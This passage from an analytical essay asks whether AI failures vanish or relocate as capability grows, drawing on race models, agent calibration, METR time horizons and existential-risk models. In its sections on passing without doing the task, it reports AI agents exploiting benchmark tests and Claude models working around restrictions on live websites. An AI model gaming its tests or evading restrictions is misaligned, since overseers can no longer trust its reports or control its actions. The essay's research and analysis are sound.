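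*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk disaster. The firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. The two models probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, whereas firms that can watch each other over time can respond when a rival speeds up.

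Fudenberg and Koh also find that a high disaster risk rules out perpetual racing, while a low risk sustains it. This complicates the competence view, because better foresight makes each step less dangerous but may also remove the fear that kept the firms from racing. The overall danger could rise or fall, since a race with a low hazard may still be safer than a slow advance with a high one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three sources of the pressure to race: impatience, the contest for the prize, and the fact that others share the hazard a lab creates. The third would push a lab to take too much risk even without a prize for coming first, because the lab counts only its own share of the harm.

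People seem to behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simple race game. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is weak evidence about AI firms and weaker evidence about AI agents, but this one suggests that falling behind makes people less careful.

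A superintelligence might not have rivals for long. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that one AI might eventually dominate the others, because software is easy to copy and small leads compound. Such an agent could wait before acting, so the race would matter only until it became dominant.

### Misjudging the edge

An agent can stay within what it can predict only if it recognises where that limit is. In early 2026, AI agents were bad at recognising it on difficult programming tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gave three models 100 hard tasks and asked them to estimate the probability that a finished attempt had succeeded.

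| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% |
| Claude | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewing agent to look for faults reduced the share of failed attempts that got a confident estimate from 72% to 45%, which is still a lot.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success before starting tasks. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so overconfidence grew by two or three percentage points. On the easier set, the best-calibrated model overestimated its chances by 13 points and the worst by 38, and small models were generally worse calibrated than large ones. Calibration therefore seems to improve with capability, which gives the competence view some support.

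Training can further improve an agent's ability to predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual results, and the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly learn which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The method also needs results to train on, and untested conditions have none. Programming tasks are more familiar to agents than such conditions, so these figures may overstate this ability.

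### How far to go

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An agent goes a distance d into untested conditions and survives with probability e^(−hd), where h is the danger per unit of distance. Better foresight lowers h. If the agent survives, it gains G(d), and if it meets with disaster it gets nothing, so

expected gain = G(d) × e^(−hd).

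Going slightly further adds to the gain at the rate G′(d), but puts everything gained so far at risk at the rate h. The best distance is where the two balance:

G′(d) = h × G(d).

If gains equal distance, G(d) = d and the condition becomes 1 = hd, so the best distance is 1/h. The chance of disaster is then 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, for any value of h. An agent with ten times better foresight therefore goes ten times as far and runs the same risk.

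**A disaster that costs extra.** Suppose a disaster also destroys 50 units that the agent already had. The expected result is

d × e^(−hd) − 50 × (1 − e^(−hd)) = (d + 50) × e^(−hd) − 50.

The agent now has d + 50 to lose, so the condition is 1 = h(d + 50) and the best distance is 1/h − 50. If h is 0.02 or more, the agent stays at home. If h is lower, it sets out, and the chance of disaster rises towards 63% as its foresight improves.

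**Gains that level off.** If G(d) = 1 − e^(−d/10), the first steps bring most of the benefit and the total never exceeds 1. The condition becomes

(1/10) × e^(−d/10) = h × (1 − e^(−d/10)),

which gives d = 10 × ln(1 + 1/(10h)). The distance grows only slowly as h falls, so the risk falls too.

| Danger per unit, h | Gains equal distance | Disaster also costs 50 | Gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
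| 0.1 | 63% (d = 10) | 0% (d = 0) | 50% (d = 7) |
| 0.01 | 63% (d = 100) | 39% (d = 50) | 21% (d = 24) |
| 0.001 | 63% (d = 1,000) | 61% (d = 950) | 4.5% (d = 46) |

The relocation view is right about the first two agents, and the competence view is right about the third. The middle column is the most surprising, because an agent with something to lose is perfectly safe while its foresight is poor and becomes dangerous as its foresight improves.

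The risk of disaster can fall even if gains have no ceiling. In the cases without an extra cost, hd at the best distance equals the percentage by which gains rise when the agent goes 1% further. If gains grow with the square root of distance, hd is always 0.5 and the risk stays at 39%. If gains grow like the logarithm of 1 + d, the risk falls slowly as h falls, from 25% when h is 0.01 to 17% when h is 0.001.

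*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) found the same pattern in a model of how long humanity should run a risky AI. The AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a yearly extinction hazard of δ, so humanity survives T years of it with probability e^(−δT). If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, each year adds the same amount, and the best T is (1/δ − 60) years. In this model, humanity should not use the AI at all if δ is 2%, but should run it for 40 years if δ is 1%, accepting a 33% chance of extinction.

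Jones gets a very different answer if well-being has an upper limit however rich people become. In one such case, the acceptable risk at a 1% hazard is only 4%. By his formula, it rises to about 5% at a hazard of 0.5%, then falls to under 3% at 0.1%. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that a planner acting for humanity tolerates little risk of extinction unless well-being can grow without limit. But Jones notes that if AI also makes people live longer, it saves lives as well as risking them, and people might then reasonably accept quite large risks.

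The distance model leaves out a great deal. Its agent chooses once and learns nothing on the way, whereas a real one might learn as it went and turn back. The model also assumes that danger is the same at every distance, though it could jump. It omits rivals, which would push the agent further out. Waiting for a lower h would improve the agent's prospects, but an agent whose gains equal distance would then go so much further that it would be no safer, much as airlines used more reliable engines to fly farther from airports.

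The agent is also assumed to know h exactly. If gains equal distance, an agent that thinks h is 0.01 when it is really 0.02 faces an 86% chance of disaster instead of the 63% it expects. If gains level off, the chance is 38% instead of 21%. Correcting for overestimated plans would help only if the agent knew how much to correct.

Another omission is the possible difference between the agent's losses and ours. Growiec and Prettner repeat Bostrom's argument that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an agent might be very careful with its own hardware and careless with people. The agent with levelling gains and an h of 0.001 goes 46 units and runs a 4.5% risk. If people are ten times as easy to destroy as the agent, their risk over the same distance is 37%. The agent would also have little reason to study dangers that threaten only people, so it might be worst at predicting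 the dangers we most need it to foresee.

Among agents that give weight to our losses, staying within what they can predict depends mainly on whether the gains from novelty level off. For a person they probably do, since a second fortune improves a life less than the first, although each extra year of life may be worth almost as much as the last. An AI that wanted to cure a list of diseases could stop once it had cured them all. An AI that wanted as much of something as possible, even something as harmless as new mathematics or happy people, might value the thousandth step into untested conditions as highly as the first.

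## As AI systems improve, do their failures disappear or move to harder tasks?

In the simplest distance model, an agent with ten times better foresight goes ten times as far and is no safer. Something similar might be happening with current AI systems, because people give them longer tasks as they improve. The evidence is limited, since a failed programming task rarely amounts to an accident. But it can show whether failures become rare everywhere, as the competence view predicts, or whether the incompetence gap moves to harder tasks.

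### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI model by the length of the tasks it can finish. Most of them work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

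METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve, which amounts to

odds of success = (H / t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number b sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. Success at 80% means odds of 4, so

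50% horizon / 80% horizon = 4^(1/b).

The ratio therefore depends only on b. If better models became dependable up to the limit of their ability, the curve would get steeper and the ratio would fall towards 1. If the whole curve moves to longer tasks without getting steeper, the ratio stays the same, and the unreliable zone doesn't shrink relative to task length.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for six recent models, using the data file that METR had online in early October 2026. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for GPT-5, which METR tested on an earlier set of tasks.

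| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
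| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Both horizons grew about seven and a half times in the eight months from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, so the ratio between them ended where it began.

Failures become much rarer when task length stays fixed, as the competence view predicts. The fitted curves give failure rates on hour-long tasks of about 34% for GPT-5 and 9% for Mythos Preview. But if people always give a model tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, GPT-5 gets 34-minute tasks, Mythos Preview gets tasks of over four hours, and both fail about a quarter of the time. Whether failures become rarer therefore depends on how quickly people lengthen the tasks, and each failure on a longer task wastes more work.

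Very high reliability is much further off. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks, but it expects a similar trend at that level. If the fitted curves held at 99%, the horizon would be very roughly half a minute for GPT-5 and three and a half minutes for Mythos Preview.

The ratios are also rough. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%, which could easily hide a modest narrowing. According to Metavert, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

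Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2 to 30 minute range, so its ratio isn't strictly comparable with the others. The six newer models all have horizons above that range, but they cover only five months.

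*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that stretched every task equally would leave the ratios between horizons unchanged. The doubling time, about four months on METR's current fit, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

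A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. If a model could predict which group a task belonged to, it could decline the hopeless ones and repeat the uncertain ones. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to their mistakes, which makes long-range prediction less necessary.

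### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Whether a model fails the same way each time matters for foresight, because people can learn to expect a failure that repeats. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

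Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, were tested on multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects, programming tasks, and questions about safety-related behaviour. On all of these, their errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The share of error due to variance also rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same problem, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to harder problems usually needing more reasoning.

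Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on hard ones. They also trained small models to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistency between attempts).

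Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Online critics objected that incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, leaves out how often the model makes errors. For example, a hypothetical model whose squared bias and variance are both 50 has a total error of 100 and an incoherence of 50%. A better model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9 has a total error of only 1, but its incoherence is 90%. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Critics also said that the first version of the team's blog post drew conclusions about superintelligence that the experiments could not support.

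The team accepted part of this criticism. One member wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team revised the post to clarify that incoherence is a share of the error and does not measure its size. But they defended asking what the remaining failures would look like, because AI companies work hard to reduce total error.

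The critics seem right that the study can't show whether accidents become rarer, but it is relevant to whether people can predict them. If errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent, a successful trial is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, even under the same conditions.

Inconsistent errors are easier to correct, though. If an agent averages n independent attempts, the expected error is

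bias² + variance / n

so a hundred attempts remove 99% of the variance and none of the bias. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts did make errors more consistent, but they note that this may be impractical when actions are irreversible. An agent can draft a reply a hundred times and send the best version, but it can shut down a reactor only once.

### A superhuman player's blind spot

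Go programs show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. Amateurs could beat this opponent at ordinary Go, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo evaluated it as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

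More search helped, but the attacker still won most games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. KataGo's developers then added positions like those in the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, which were training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old ring.

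KataGo had trained on very few of the positions in which it failed, because two good players almost never produce them. It had learned from millions of games against itself, and the rules of Go never change, but those games tested a smaller range of positions than they appeared to. This favours the view that failures move rather than disappear.

The evidence is weaker for accidents than for attacks, because finding KataGo's gap took a deliberate search, and natural hazards such as bad weather involve no such search. But a planning agent does search for the highest-scoring plan, and if its model of the world has a similar gap, a wide search might find a plan that exploits it.

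### Passing without doing the task

AI agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. In the Scale AI study *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five sets of test tasks. Language models judged each run from its record, and a second judge challenged the first one's verdict. Luo and colleagues counted a run as exploitation only if the record showed how the agent had got round the test, that it had done so intentionally, and that this had affected its grade.

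Exploitation was most common on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The figures include only tasks that the compared models had passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

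Sampling probably doesn't explain the rise. Opus 4.7, the older model, had three attempts at each task, while Fable 5 had only one. A task counted as exploited if any passing attempt exploited it, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to be counted as exploiting a task. On the other four sets of tasks, Fable 5's exploit rate was 10% or less.

The kind of failure also changed. GPT-5.1 Codex had another 29 unearned passes that showed too little evidence of deliberate exploitation, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only two. The older model more often got credit for inadequate work, and the newer one more often found a way around the test. This fits the relocation view, because a weakness in a test does no harm until an agent is capable enough to exploit it.

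The drop is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not give all the models the same access to outside information, so the newest ones may have had fewer opportunities to exploit the tasks. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains only a little of the drop, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 exploited 24 and Fable 5.1 exploited 4. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the drop to better alignment.

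Even so, the newer models seem to have solved more tasks properly. Out of 70 tasks, Fable 5 passed 52, but only 13 passes were free of confirmed exploitation. Fable 5.1 passed 36, 32 of them without confirmed exploitation. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought the model had got worse. Fable 5 might have solved more tasks properly if it had tried, so the true improvement could be smaller than these counts suggest.

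Repairing a test can also shift the problem to a different shortcut. In one of three case studies, the first repair blocked the known shortcut, but one of seven new attempts reached the same information another way. None of the attempts made after a second repair did. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend testing every repair with new attempts by capable agents. This is expensive but seems wise.

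METR (2026) detected cheating on its tasks at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to Metavert, the model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

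These failures surprised the people who wrote the tests more than the agents, because an agent that deliberately gets round a test has correctly predicted that it will pass. The audit is therefore good evidence that overseers' foresight can fall behind as an agent improves, though it provides little evidence about the limits of the agent's own foresight.

Failures during testing sometimes affect real systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

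The competence view assumes that a capable agent holds back when it reaches the limits of its understanding. In these cases the models did not hold back, and the company had to restrict them. A few incidents can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more or less common. But the incidents did little harm and led to a change of practice, much as near misses do in aviation.

### Work that is hard to mark

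Most of METR's original tasks have a clear goal that a computer can check. METR has since added longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The best models' test designs still improved in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

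Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its own employees, although two lead Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. That is a big improvement, though staff choose the tasks and may pick harder ones as the agents improve.

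Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. He estimates that extrapolating METR's trend gives 80% horizons (the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time) 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is loose because it sets extrapolations for tidy tasks against company measurements of messy ones, but it fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. If progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, success on those tasks will make a model look ready for other work before it is, much as the success of the George Washington Bridge made the Tacoma Narrows design look safe to its engineers.

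All of this evidence comes from tasks where people could recognise a failure. Professionals had finished most of METR's tasks, or could at least estimate how long they would take. Hägele and colleagues needed a right answer to measure bias. Luo and colleagues could compare what an agent did with what the task required, and the rules of Go determine who has won. KataGo can predict further ahead than any person, but only in Go. The AI proofs of 2026 went beyond what people had managed, but a computer can check them, and an error in one does no damage.

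None of these systems foresees the consequences of large actions in the world better than people do, so they provide no evidence about systems that could. The constant ratio might hold for such systems, or it might fall if they became much better at recognising their own mistakes. This would be difficult to test with METR's method, because METR has to pay somebody to work for a month to time a month-long task, and it can't assign a length to a task that no human can finish.

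## Would the supply of unprecedented actions ever run out?

Unforeseeable consequences can keep relocating only while agents still have unprecedented actions to take. Those actions might run out at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when a civilisation's productive power and control over nature are close to the greatest that anyone could achieve. A civilisation would have to survive every earlier stage to get there, but little that it did afterwards would be new. The competence view might therefore be right in the end even if the relocation view were right about all the earlier stages.

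### Steps and states

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides dangers into state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition, so it builds up with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2050 than by 2040, unless somebody learns to deflect it. A step risk comes from a change, such as the first test of a new kind of bomb, and an agent faces it once, however slowly it approaches the change. EA Forum's *State vs step risk* adds that there is no general presumption for or against delaying a step, because the right choice depends on the particular risk.

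Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to an AI company. The company faces a state risk every month it operates its current model, and a step risk whenever it trains a stronger one. If it advances half as fast, it spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles the state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. If all the hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and an 11% chance of catastrophe.

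How long an agent should prepare for a step therefore depends on how safe it is while it waits. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity. For disasters that people cause, it uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year. Over a century, the natural risk adds up to at most 0.012%, and the human-caused risk to about 9.5%. An agent that had already ended war and similar dangers could sensibly wait a century to make a step very slightly safer, while humanity today would need a much larger improvement to justify the same delay.

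### Why falling risk is not enough

Suppose an agent takes one step after another, with risks p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Its chance of surviving them all is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)). If the risks add up to infinity, the probability of survival tends to zero. If their sum is finite, the risks from some step onwards add up to less than a half, so the chance of disaster at any point from that step on is also less than a half. The probability of survival is then positive, provided no single step is certain to be fatal.

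If the risks at successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite. The chance of surviving n steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which cancels to 1/(n + 1) and tends to zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the chance of surviving n steps is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which tends to one half.

| Steps taken | Survival with risks 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Survival with risks 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … |
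|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

At its thousandth step, the agent in the middle column has only about a 0.1% risk of an accident, and its recent record would look very safe. Yet it has an even chance of surviving the next thousand or so steps, and then an even chance of surviving the two thousand after that. Showing that accidents become rarer per step is therefore not enough to support the competence view, because they also have to become rarer fast enough.

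An agent that learns only from its own record is in this position. Suppose it thinks every step carries the same unknown risk, and at first considers all values of that risk equally likely. After n safe steps, it should use Laplace's rule of succession to put the risk of the next one at 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A clean record alone can never make it expect to survive forever. It needs some other reason to think the steps are safe, such as a well-tested theory that covers them.

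The sum is also finite if the steps end. With a constant risk of 1% per step, an agent has an 82% chance of surviving 20 steps but almost no chance of surviving 1,000. Limiting how much a single disaster can destroy would also help. A civilisation spread over many star systems could survive the loss of one, although vacuum decay would eventually reach many of the others.

### Is there an end?

Technological maturity can't mean having tried everything. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen concludes that people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of the possible technologies, however long and hard they explore.

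Most of these untried inventions would be new combinations of familiar parts. Surprises about the basic laws of physics might run out, if there are only so many laws to find. Surprises about combinations probably would not, since people already know the equations for nearly all of chemistry and still can't calculate what most new drugs will do. But a bad drug harms the people who take it, and a civilisation can survive many of those. Whether serious surprises run out depends on how many untried combinations could do enormous damage, and nobody knows how many could. If Deutsch is right that knowledge can grow without limit, the supply of untried inventions may never run out.

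### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology. No one has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

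Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

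Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. Many cities would have been destroyed even in the optimistic version.

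Szilard would have foreseen this disaster, so it is poor evidence for a limit on foresight. It shows that one person's foresight gives little protection when thousands of others can act. Another of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability is closer to an accident: a technology carries a hidden risk that causes devastation by default once people discover the technology. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

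The urn is slightly misleading because it gives each ball a fixed colour. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the danger of an invention depends on what else exists. For example, the effect of an effective missile shield depends on whether it comes before or after many countries have long-range missiles. Bostrom also allows for this, saying that a vulnerability closes once people can afford a good enough defence. A dangerous invention therefore puts the world into a risky state that may last for a few years or forever. Nielsen suspects that there are also "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against whatever else people had invented.

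### Dangers that only understanding reveals

Even experts might not see a black ball coming. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks this was a reasonable mistake. Bringing two lumps of metal together quickly doesn't look like a way to destroy a city unless you know a lot of then-recent physics.

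Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. A little pure oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain across the planet. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood a lot of chemistry, and after that anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only needs to be possible.

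It also exposes a gap in the natural-precedent argument, which on this planet would be that if such a fire could start, it would have started by now. Nielsen replies to arguments of this kind that nature tries arrangements of matter more or less at random, and even in billions of years it tries only a negligible share of them. A person who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous arrangement. This objection is good where the danger needs a special arrangement, but it is weaker for cosmic rays, which have repeatedly done much of what colliders do.

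The planet is a less clear case against the competence view than it first appears. A chemist who understood magnesium could predict the fire, or burn a spoonful of sand in a sealed box to find out. The accident happens only if somebody makes oxygen and sparks before anyone understands what they do to the sand. A capable agent is therefore safe from such dangers if it understands them before it can set them off. The inhabitants would still be in danger from one another, because a malicious chemist could use the same knowledge to start the fire.

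In his 2026 essay, Nielsen adds that defences don't automatically keep up with discoveries, because they often require a whole society to change. Americans spend more than $300 billion a year on protection against fire, including safer materials, alarms and building rules. A superintelligence might discover new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while building codes and public institutions kept changing at about their present speed.

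### Growing rich enough to be careful

The case on the other side is that knowledge also brings protection, and the wealth to pay for it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology, A, grows at a steady rate. Society consumes a share x of what it could produce and gives up the rest for the sake of safety, for instance by monitoring for pandemics or banning risky methods. The yearly hazard is

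hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where α is how strongly technology raises the danger and β is how strongly sacrifice lowers it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so they sacrifice nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later they have more to lose and less use for another purchase. They sacrifice a growing share of their potential output, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

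The first condition is that β exceeds α. If people keep consumption fixed and put every gain in output into safety, the hazard changes in proportion to A^(α − β), which falls only if β is larger. The second condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being has a ceiling.

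| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/time | Zero |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Positive |

The middle row is the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 again, in which people grow steadily more careful but still eventually die out. As in the distance model, the outcome depends heavily on whether the gains level off.

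Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a γ of 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger. They chose some of the numbers to make the graph clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

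This benefit of speed comes from state risk. Suppose instead that the danger lies in the steps themselves, that the yearly hazard grows with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, and that safety policy doesn't change. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). It falls by 29% if ζ is ½, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises by 41% if ζ is 1½. When each experiment carries its own risk regardless of how many others are under way, ζ is 1 and speed makes no difference, though stopping altogether would be safest. But some risky technologies already exist, and a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero.

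They acknowledge that their results depend on good policy and on all technologies speeding up together. If protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technologies speed up, the total risk can go from finite to infinite. The hazard might also never decline if countries fail to coordinate, or if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger. In an earlier model by Aschenbrenner alone, catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

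A more basic problem for unforeseen dangers is that the planner in the model knows the formula for the hazard. Real people can pay only for protection against dangers they suspect, or for general resilience of the kind Wildavsky recommended. The inhabitants of the magnesium planet would not have spent anything on fire brigades, however rich they became. The model gives good reason to think that wealthy societies will deal with known risks, but much weaker reason to think they will deal with surprises.

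### One agent or many

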